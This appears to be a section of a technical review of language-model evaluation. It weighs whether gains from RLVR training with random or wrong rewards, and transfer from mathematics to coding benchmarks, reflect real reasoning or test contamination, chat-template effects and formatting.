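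### Audits of rewriting and results for 2026 models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark, including paraphrase, translation, added context and new questions based on the old ones. They trained ten models on the original test questions and compared each model's results before and after. They argue that similar average scores aren't enough, because a model could solve two questions on the old test and two different ones on the new test. They therefore use two measures that compare results question by question:

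- Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, in the old and new versions.
- Resistance is the share of updated questions on which the model's result stays the same after it has trained on the original test.

No method was significantly more resistant than the unchanged test on every one of the five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures. Paraphrasing a test is therefore weak protection. The audit is weaker evidence about VAR-MATH, since it didn't include templates with answers worked out by hand, and GSM8K was its only mathematics test. Low resistance can also come from real learning, since training on GSM8K questions teaches some arithmetic.

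Tests of 2026 models mostly change the wording and keep the answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes to the text of AIME 2024 and 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. All the models did fairly well when the changes only substituted words, and the large drops came from changes to the structure of the text. A model can fail to decipher restructured text whether or not it has memorized the question, so Claude's result is poor evidence of contamination.

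*Magenta* (2026), a paper on combining language models with a proof checker, tests models on ordinary paraphrases of AIME 2026 questions. K2-Horizon-375B's score fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and a much smaller version's fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. The exam has only 30 questions, so these drops amount to one question for the larger model and three for the smaller, which could easily be chance. The paper describes changing the numbers, and with them the answers, as the stronger test. Researchers can also have a program generate problems from scratch, as Wu and colleagues did with random arithmetic in their RLVR experiments.

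## Training with random or wrong rewards

Wu and colleagues built their arithmetic problems to explain a surprising result in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025). That paper found that RLVR could raise a model's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points even when the rewards did not depend on whether its answers were right. A gain of the same size under ordinary training may therefore not mean that the model has learned any mathematics.

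### Gains from uninformative rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR, the public set of contest problems, and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1:

- Correct answer: the answer matches the known one.
- Majority vote: the answer matches the one the model gave most often in 64 attempts before training.
- Wrong answer: the researchers kept only questions on which the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer.
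- Random: every answer has a 50% chance of a reward.
- Format: the response contains a "boxed" answer, right or wrong.

The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table gives its gains in percentage points and the scores they imply.

| Reward | Gain | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
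| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Training with random rewards eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points at every reward probability tried, from 0.1% to 70%.

By contrast, random and wrong-answer rewards left the scores of Llama and Olmo 2 models about the same or lowered them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains shrank on newer questions. On AIME 2024, it gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

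### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues think that the training brings out useful habits the model learned in pretraining. Their main example is code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program as part of its working and predicts its output without running it. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short program, gave its output as 10.816653826391969 and correctly simplified this to 3√13.

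Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained Python. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. (The paper also gives the second figure as 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing Python to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

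The model may simply use code on easier questions, so Shao and colleagues also made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers but did worse with code than without it, and 93.9% of its improvement came from questions on which it stopped using code.

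Writing code can't be the only behavior behind the gains. When Shao and colleagues gave format rewards only to answers without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved. But when they added the same condition to the wrong-answer reward, the model's MATH-500 gain was as large as without it. They suggest that the model may also have learned to repeat itself less.

Code reasoning is also hard to separate from memory. The model may write a program and then supply the output from memory, as its answer of 601 to an AIME 2024 question suggests. A shift toward code could therefore be partly a shift toward recall. Shao and colleagues report that the model stays accurate when the numbers in common test questions change, which would be evidence against recall. But in VAR-MATH, changing the numbers in AMC 2023 questions sharply lowered the model's score.

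### How GRPO can respond to random rewards

These experiments mostly use a form of RLVR called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1.
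3. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.
4. The program usually makes several updates from the same answers. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set share, typically 20%, in the direction of an update, clipping cancels any further push in that direction.

For each token, GRPO tries to increase

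min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and ε is the clipping limit of 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of that range.

With random rewards, a token is as likely to get an upward push as a downward one, so without clipping the pushes cancel on average. Clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20%, clipping blocks pushes that would move it further in that direction but allows pushes the other way.

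For a token with a probability of 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the updates that remain after clipping tend to bring the probability back whenever it leaves that range. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit. Clipping can then help the probability recover if it falls below 0.68 but never brings it back down after a rise, so the probability tends to increase. The same is true of any token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 83%. Random rewards can therefore make a model even more likely to produce tokens that already had a high probability.

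Both sides of the dispute use this mechanism. Wu and colleagues think the strongly preferred tokens are memorized answers, while Shao and colleagues think they reflect habits such as writing code. Clipping is consistent with both views. In its February 2026 revision, *Spurious Rewards* makes clipping its main explanation and says the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

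Researchers also disagree about whether clipping matters in practice. Shao and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they removed it, although some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that runs without clipping often improved and that runs with it could get worse. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The paper also calculates that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter over hundreds of updates, because it always pushes in the same direction, while the larger part averages out to zero when rewards are random.

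Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with other training algorithms under random rewards. Scores stayed flat with two simpler algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, but could rise or fall considerably with GRPO and a related method, PPO. A single successful run with random rewards is therefore weak evidence, since another run might have lowered the score. They also tested GRPO on a simple problem of choosing among options, with no language model involved. It still favored the options that were more likely at the start, which supports the idea of a built-in bias.

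### The memory account and RandomCalculation

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve answers it memorized in pretraining, since it can complete many MATH-500 questions when given only part of the text. They reason that if the gains came from the model's mathematical ability, random rewards should also help it on new problems.

To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions and called the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. The program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

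45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

and its answer is 8586.00036544592. The model would almost never match all those digits, so a reward of 1 or 0 would teach it little. For the correct-answer condition, Wu and colleagues instead used a graded reward:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here, a is the model's answer, b is the right one, and ε is now a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the example gets a reward of almost 1. An answer of 8500 loses the full half point for absolute error but almost nothing for relative error, so it gets about 0.495.

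Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation each time. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and the model trained with them eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable results with at most small gains, which faded on the 10-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to the model learning the answer format. A reward that favored less accurate answers quickly ruined performance.

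### Why RandomCalculation does not isolate contamination

The model could have memorized MATH-500 but not RandomCalculation. The two tests also differ in several other ways that could affect the result:

| | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a method and carry it out | Carry out a given calculation |
| Typical answer | A short number or expression | A long decimal |
| Correct-answer reward | 1 or 0 | Graded by closeness |
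| Training questions | DeepScaleR, a separate set | Problems from the same generator |
| Seen in pretraining | Many questions | None |

Shao and colleagues' explanation also predicts little gain on RandomCalculation. A model can do better on a word problem by switching to a more suitable style of working, but no change of style will let it reliably multiply and divide long decimals without running code. We would therefore expect random rewards to fail on 10-step arithmetic, as they did, whether the MATH-500 gains came from memory or from habits.

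The result is evidence against the broader claim that random rewards improve a strong model's mathematics in general. It also shows that the model can learn something from correct rewards that it couldn't have memorized, at least when the training and validation problems are of the same kind.

Wu and colleagues offer further evidence of memorization. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the model gave high probabilities to the digits in its answers both before and after training with random rewards. On 10-step arithmetic, these probabilities varied much more. Memorization would produce this difference, but it would also appear if the MATH-500 problems were easier, because a model usually gives a high probability to a final number that follows directly from its working.

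They also used ROUGE-L to compare the wording of the model's responses before and after training. On MATH-500, the overlap was 0.601 with random rewards and 0.555 with correct ones. They conclude that random rewards lead the model to retrieve old answers, while correct rewards lead to new reasoning. But a similar difference appeared on 10-step arithmetic (0.251 with random rewards and 0.193 with correct ones), where the model had no old answers to retrieve. A simpler explanation is that random rewards teach the model less, so its responses change less.

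### How much the chat template explains

A chat template is the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Developers add it when they train a model for conversation, so a base model has had little or no training with it. Wu and colleagues tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, always selecting the most likely next token. It scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. The score of the version trained for conversation barely changed, from 82.2% with the template to 83.6% without it.

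Shao and colleagues' starting score of 49.4% is close to the untrained model's score with the template. Training with random rewards raised it to 70.8%, slightly below the 72.2% that the untrained model scores without a template. Wrong-answer rewards raised it to 73.5%, which is also about the same as the untrained model's score. Only majority-vote and correct-answer rewards raised it clearly above 72.2%. Measured from 72.2%, the gain from correct-answer rewards shrinks from 29 points to about 6, so most of the apparent improvement was available without training.

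Wu and colleagues treat this recovery as a sign of memorization, but the template also lowers scores on questions the model can't have seen. It reduced the model's average score over 16 attempts per question from 9.5% to 5.8% on the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench and from 6.9% to 3.5% on AIME 2025. Training that only reversed this drop would raise scores on new questions too.

The template could explain much of the difference between the two AIME exams. Removing it raises the model's score by 6.9 points on AIME 2024 but only 3.3 on AIME 2025, because the model solves few of the newer questions with or without it. Shao and colleagues' smaller gains on AIME 2025 are therefore weak evidence that the larger gains on AIME 2024 came from memorization.

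Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several RLVR papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt. A commenter on their LessWrong post, *incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent llm*, objected that a better test setup might add the same 15 points to the trained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu replied that retesting all the models in one setup would be ideal. The objection also applies to the comparison with 72.2%, which is only fair if the trained model gains little from dropping the template. A further gain of 21 points would take the model trained with random rewards to about 92%, which seems unlikely for this model, but a smaller gain is possible.

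### Evidence from inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. During training with wrong-answer rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and Olmo 2, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, their clean control, the perplexity of the answers stayed high.

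They then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and checked how often this produced the right answer. It worked well up to layer 20 but much less well from layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening certain neurons, they could raise or lower the model's score on the contaminated tests.

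These experiments show that the training changed something specific in Qwen, but the evidence that it was memory depends on how Yan and colleagues chose the questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. That would also include questions the model solved because it had switched to code or learned the answer format. The neurons they found may therefore control whatever improved, which need not be recall.

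MinervaMath, one of the tests they chose, also fits poorly with the explanation that the model had memorized the tests. They studied MATH-500 and MinervaMath because these had the largest gains from uninformative rewards. But when Wu and colleagues gave the model fragments of MinervaMath questions, it completed almost none of them, so there is little direct evidence that it had memorized that test.

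Yan and colleagues also saw a small gain on LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The researchers suggest that it had learned to present its solutions properly or to use abilities it already had, which is similar to Shao and colleagues' explanation.

### Gains on tasks that had not leaked

A different team, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), gave the most direct reply to the memory account in *Mirage or Method?*, released in August 2025. They tried random rewards on logic tasks as well as mathematics. Their key test was KOR-Bench, whose questions depend on rules stated in the question instead of outside knowledge. KOR-Bench came out in October 2024, after both of the models they trained. Neither model could complete any of its Operation questions, which define new arithmetic symbols, when given only part of the question.

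The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| KOR-Bench: Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| KOR-Bench: Counterfactual | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| KOR-Bench: Logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| KOR-Bench: Cipher | 4.8 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |

The 26-point gain on Operation is larger than the gain on MATH-500, so leaked test questions aren't necessary for random rewards to work. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost 5.7 points on MATH-500, gained 8.8 on Operation. *Mirage or Method?* explains both results by how good the model already is at a task, measured by its pass@k before training. Random rewards helped on Operation and Counterfactual, where pass@k was high, and mostly failed where it was low, although the gain on SynLogic doesn't fit this pattern.

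Some of the Operation gain may again come from answer formatting, since rewarding Qwen2.5-7B only for using the right answer format raised its score by 10 points. The remaining 16 points are too many to be due to chance alone on a test of 250 questions, the size implied by the scores.

Chen and colleagues also think that strong models benefit most. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. This is poor evidence against contamination, because they report signs that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 were contaminated with MATH-500. But a smaller Qwen-Math model, probably also contaminated, gained much less, so contamination alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce large gains.

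To explain why strength should matter, they calculate how much useful signal random rewards destroy. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss is

c(G − c) / G

When c of G answers are correct, the loss is c(G − c)/G. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 3 if 12 are, so a strong model loses less. But ordinary correct rewards would supply a useful signal of exactly the same size, so random rewards remove all of it on average, however strong the model is. The calculation can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their scores rise.

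Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new grade-school arithmetic problems to avoid leaked questions. They used these to train versions of Olmo 2 saved at different points in its original training. For the version saved at the end of ordinary pretraining, random rewards raised accuracy by only 4.3 points on average, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5. The next stage of Olmo 2's training used a smaller, selected set of data with more task-related material. For a version saved shortly after this stage began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

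The results behind that average were very uneven. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others gained little or nothing. At eleven other points in the same stage, the average change was usually below 10 percentage points and sometimes negative. Reporting only the best run would make random rewards look far more dependable than they are.

Mao and colleagues also trained the two versions of Olmo on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later version improved more, by 13.7 points compared with 2.9 on one set of answers. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation, because the random rewards went to the same right and wrong answers for both versions.

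In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. With random tokens alone, no run went above 23%. The model can't have learned to solve problems from random tokens, so the training must have made it better at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues accept that this improvement could be as superficial as choosing words more reliably.

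Random rewards can therefore work without memorized answers, and the chat template and code reasoning show that Qwen had unused ability on MATH-500. Memorization may still have added to Qwen's gains there, since the model had seen so many of the questions, but none of these experiments measures how much it contributed.

### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

To measure how much of the gain comes from memory, researchers would have to vary the model's exposure to the test questions while keeping the task, format and reward the same. They could write 500 new contest-style questions and add a random half, with solutions, to a model's pretraining data. They would then train the model with random rewards on unrelated problems and test it on both halves.

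If the gains come from memory, the score should rise mainly on the leaked half, whereas better habits or formatting should raise it about equally on both. With 250 questions in each half, chance would rarely make scores near 50% differ by more than 9 points, so the test could detect an effect as large as the one on MATH-500. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the result was stable, and testing with and without the chat template would separate out the effect of formatting. The experiment would also need a pretrained model that responds to random rewards, and many models don't.

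A test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself would take fewer resources. Researchers would change the numbers in MATH-500 questions, check that the new versions were equally hard, and compare the gains from random rewards on both versions. Equal gains would rule out memorized answers as the main cause, but not memorized methods.

Random rewards are also useful as a control in ordinary RLVR studies. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding runs with uninformative rewards and testing several model families. If a new training method raises Qwen's score by 20 points and random rewards raise it by 18, the method itself may account for only 2 of those 20 points.

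## Training on mathematics and testing on code

Because a MATH-500 score can rise even with random rewards, researchers often look for evidence of better reasoning in a second subject. They usually apply RLVR to mathematics problems only, then test the model in-domain on MATH-500 or AIME and out-of-domain on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. They take a gain on both as a sign that the model reasons better. *SHAPE* (2026), which describes a training method that favors concise reasoning, follows this design. Training on mathematics raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score by 3.2%, and the paper concludes that "logical rigor" carries over from mathematics to programming.

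The model can't have learned the solutions to the coding problems from the mathematics training. But a coding score can also rise because the model formats its programs better, writes longer answers or gets better at recalling solutions from pretraining.

### Coding scores after training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same problems from MATH and DeepScaleR. One version was trained with supervised learning to imitate a larger model's solutions that had correct answers, and the other was trained with ordinary RLVR. Both versions scored at least 85% on MATH-500, but reinforcement learning raised the LiveCodeBench score by 11 points, while supervised training lowered it by 8. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 public models. Most of the models that did well in mathematics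 had not improved in other subjects, and those that had improved were mainly trained with reinforcement learning.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started its mathematics-only stage from stronger models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. That stage used about 49,000 problems from DeepScaleR and NuminaMath. Unlike most such studies, the paper reports LiveCodeBench scores for two separate time windows.

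Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed the correct answers altogether. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model for being confident in what it writes. It measures confidence as

self-certainty = −(1 / (T × V)) × Σ log(V × p)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and p is the probability the model gives to each vocabulary token at each position. The sum runs over all positions and all tokens. If the model considers every token equally likely, each p is 1/V and the score is zero. The score rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Zhao and colleagues used this score in place of the usual reward in GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 MATH training problems.

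In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was already instruction-tuned, on the same problems.

The table gives scores before and after training, in percent.

| Study and training | Starting model | Mathematics test | LiveCodeBench problems | LiveCodeBench score |
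|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, confidence | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500: 54.4 → 61.2 | "v6" | 9.3 → 15.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, correct answers | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500: 54.4 → 63.6 | "v6" | 9.3 → 8.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, correct answers | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025: 39.0 → 52.5 | August 2024 to February 2025 | 37.6 → 44.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, same run | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025: 39.0 → 52.5 | February to May 2025 | 34.1 → 37.6 |
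| Huan and colleagues, correct answers | Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500: 60.4 → 87.8 | "LiveCodeBench2" | 29.7 → 40.6 |
| Huan and colleagues, supervised | Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500: 60.4 → 85.0 | "LiveCodeBench2" | 29.7 → 21.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues, correct answers | Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500: 75.5 → 87.4 | Undated | 29.4 → 35.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues, supervised | Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500: 75.5 → 87.7 | Undated | 29.4 → 18.8 |
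| Cheng and colleagues, correct answers | Gemma-3-12B-IT | MATH-500: 80.9 → 82.9 | Undated | 30.5 → 30.8 |

Mathematics training can raise a coding score, but the size of the gain is unpredictable. Two teams trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning on much the same problems, and Huan and colleagues got nearly twice the coding gain of the other team. Part of the reason may be that their model also became better at mathematics, scoring 38.0% on AIME 2025 compared with 25.2% for the other team's. Gemma hardly improved at either mathematics or coding.

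### Formatting and underrated starting scores

Some of the starting scores Zhao and colleagues report can't be fair measures of programming skill. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0% on LiveCodeBench because it wrote repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts. Intuitor raised this to 9.9%. Qwen2.5-7B started at 2.6%, well below the 3-billion-parameter model's 9.3%, though the larger model is unlikely to be the worse programmer. Zhao and colleagues noticed that, before training, it would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Ordinary GRPO on mathematics raised its coding score to 20.0%, and much of that gain probably came from learning to stop after answering the question.

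If so, models that already answer properly should gain less. Qwen3-14B went from 35.8% to 35.6% after Intuitor, although its MATH-500 score rose by four points. But Qwen2.5-14B started at a respectable 22.0% and still gained about 8 points with either reward, so formatting may not be the whole explanation.

Two other results cast doubt on whether mathematics training caused the 3-billion-parameter model's gain. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model on programming problems from Codeforces, in a shorter run with a lower learning rate, and its coding score was again 15.3%. They then repeated the mathematics training with different KL penalties, which limit how far a model can drift from its starting point. The coding score was 15.3% with a penalty of 0.005, 9.0% with 0.0001 and 8.1% with none, while the MATH-500 score stayed between 59.8% and 61.6%. A general improvement in reasoning shouldn't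 depend so heavily on a setting that barely affects mathematics scores. The ability to write a program in the required form might depend on it, because a model can easily lose that ability as it drifts.

The starting score also depends on who measures it. Huan and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B-Base at 60.4% on MATH-500, while Cheng and colleagues measured 75.5%. The two trained models finished within half a point of each other, so almost all of the difference between the 27-point and 12-point gains comes from the starting scores. On ACPBench, a test of planning, the two starting scores were 10.7% and 54.3%.

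This difference has a large effect on Huan and colleagues' main measure of transfer, the Transferability Index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in other subjects) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the rise in score divided by the starting score, so tests with very low starting scores dominate the average. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, ACPBench accounts for 87% of the total relative gain across the four other reasoning tests. The index calculated from the published scores is about 84, although Huan and colleagues report 79.6. It would be about 14 with the ACPBench starting score that Cheng and colleagues measured. The index can also be high when the score on one test falls, as with the supervised model, which has an index of 68.6 despite a lower LiveCodeBench score after training.

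LiveCodeBench doesn't have this problem in these two studies, since the starting scores were 29.7% and 29.4%. The gains of 11 and 6 points on code are therefore more believable than the much larger ones on planning. But the base model might score higher than 29% with a better prompt.

A useful control is to train the same model on something other than mathematics. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where and What to Reward?*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 prompts per run. One run used competition mathematics and rewarded correct answers. Another used general chat prompts, and a second model scored the quality of each response without being given a correct answer.

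| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME, average of 2024 to 2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| MBPP | 44.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 |

On HumanEval, the scores after chat training and mathematics training were within one problem of each other. A study with only the mathematics run might have attributed the entire 24-point gain to mathematical reasoning. Mathematics training did slightly better than chat training on AIME and MBPP.

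Yin and colleagues think the models did learn to reason better. When they sorted the errors on MATH-500, they found that the base model reasoned correctly but formatted its answer badly in only 1.8% of its responses, too few to explain a gain of eight points. But that analysis covers only mathematics, and a base model may have more trouble with the format of a programming task. HumanEval and MBPP are also old public tests, so the chat-trained model could have become better at recalling their solutions.

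### Longer answers

Reinforcement learning often makes a model write more before it answers. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit on response length from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens during training, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response grew from about 4,000 tokens to 6,500 within 500 steps, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 55% to 62%. Zhao and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter model wrote much longer answers when trained with Intuitor than when trained with rewards for correct answers, and only the Intuitor version improved at writing code.

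Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to test ideas and find mistakes, in code as well as in mathematics. Whether this counts as better reasoning depends partly on the definition. The trained model solves more problems, but the starting model might have solved them too if it had been made to continue. Researchers could test this by forcing the starting model to keep working until it had used as many tokens as the trained one. If it then did equally well, the training had mainly taught the model to reason for longer. Length probably doesn't explain the gain in *SHAPE*, because that method favors short answers.

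### Coding problems the model may have seen

Many transfer studies don't give the dates of their LiveCodeBench problems, so readers can't check whether the problems were new to the starting model. Zhao and colleagues use the label "v6", which could mean the whole collection or only the newest 175 problems. Their starting score of 9.3% doesn't fit a test on 175 problems with one answer each, because 16 correct answers would be 9.1% and 17 would be 9.7%. They probably used the whole collection, about two thirds of which was already public when Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024. Huan and colleagues' "LiveCodeBench2" is probably the second release, which ends in May 2024, almost a year before Qwen3 came out.

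Chen and colleagues provide better evidence by testing on problems from two time windows. The starting models came out in January 2025, so they can't have trained on the problems from February to May. Both models still improved on these problems, the smaller by 3.5 points and the larger by 3.0, so recalled solutions can't be the cause. The gains were only about half as large as in the earlier window, where the larger model gained 5.5 points.

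That doesn't show that recall produced the other half, because the smaller gain could be due to chance or to harder problems. If the gain varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a plausible assumption, the margin of error is about 4 points for a gain on 175 questions and about 5 points for the difference between the two windows.

*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast between an old test and a live one. Training a model on integration problems raised its score by 5.8 points on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra tests, but by only 1.4 on LiveCodeBench. Relative to the model's starting scores of 62.4% and 18.4%, the gains are similar, at 9% and 8%, so the difference in points need not reflect contamination of HumanEval.

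Splitting the results by date is a simple precaution against contamination. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) uses mathematics to train methods for stopping a model's reasoning early, then tests them on code. It reports results separately for 549 problems from before August 2024 and 416 later ones, and warns that Qwen3 may have been trained on the earlier set. The split doesn't help with Olmo 3, because that model's training cutoff is later than both sets.

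### Gains on a contest newer than the model

Testing a model on a new mathematics contest checks for memorization more directly than testing it on a different subject. AIME 2026 took place in February 2026, long after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came out. In *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, May 2026), a new form of RLVR raised this model's score on the contest from 5.3% to 17.8%. The RLVR problems came from DAPO-Math-17K and OpenR1-Math, which both date from 2025, so neither they nor the model's original training data can have included the contest questions.

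The method has a model write misleading hints for itself. The model first tries a problem several times without hints, then writes the hints and tries again with each one in the prompt. The reward for a hint is the drop in success rate it causes. If the model is right in six of eight attempts without the hint and two of eight with it, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The model also gets the usual reward for correct answers, with and without hints, so it learns to resist the hints, which do not appear in the tests.

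The table gives the average percentage score over 32 attempts per question for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The middle column is for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with the same computing budget.

| Contest | Before training | DAPO | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 22.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 17.8 |
| HMMT 2026 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 8.5 |

The model gained 12.6 points on AIME 2024 and 12.5 on AIME 2026. By contrast, LIMR and Oat-Zero lost almost all of their AIME 2024 gains on AIME 2025. The model's AIME 2026 gain is about four questions out of 30, and its margin of error would be 9 points, assuming the same variation between questions.

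Some of the improvement may still come from the test settings. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with no top-p limit, which allows a model to produce unlikely words. RLVR tends to make word choices less random, so these settings may lower a trained model's score less. But DAPO should have much the same effect, and it gained only 4 points on AIME 2026. The remaining 8 or so points more likely come from something the model learned from the hints. That could be sounder reasoning or familiarity with the problem types that recur in contests, and a contest that uses those types can't distinguish the two.

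### When the coding score does not rise

A model can learn real mathematics without writing better programs, so an unchanged coding score does not show that it has only memorized mathematics. The model may know the right algorithm and fail to implement it, or write a correct program that runs too slowly to pass the tests.

One transfer test can also miss gains that another detects. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B, trained with correct-answer rewards, showed no gain on LiveCodeBench but rose from 23.6% to 34.1% on CRUXEval-O, where a model reads a short program and predicts its output. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) found no improvement on LiveCodeBench when a model trained on mathematics had one attempt at each problem. The model did better when it could respond to feedback over several turns, as it had in training.

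A falling score is also weak evidence of memorization. Cheng and colleagues' supervised Qwen model scored 48.7% on AIME 2025, almost twice the score of the version trained with reinforcement learning, but its coding score fell by more than 10 points and its score on a standard instruction-following test fell from 66.2% to 22.0%. Training a model to imitate another model's solutions can disrupt other learned behavior, including writing code in the format a checking program requires. Gemma's coding score fell further, from 30.5% to 8.9%. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they probably resembled Gemma's own output less than Qwen's.

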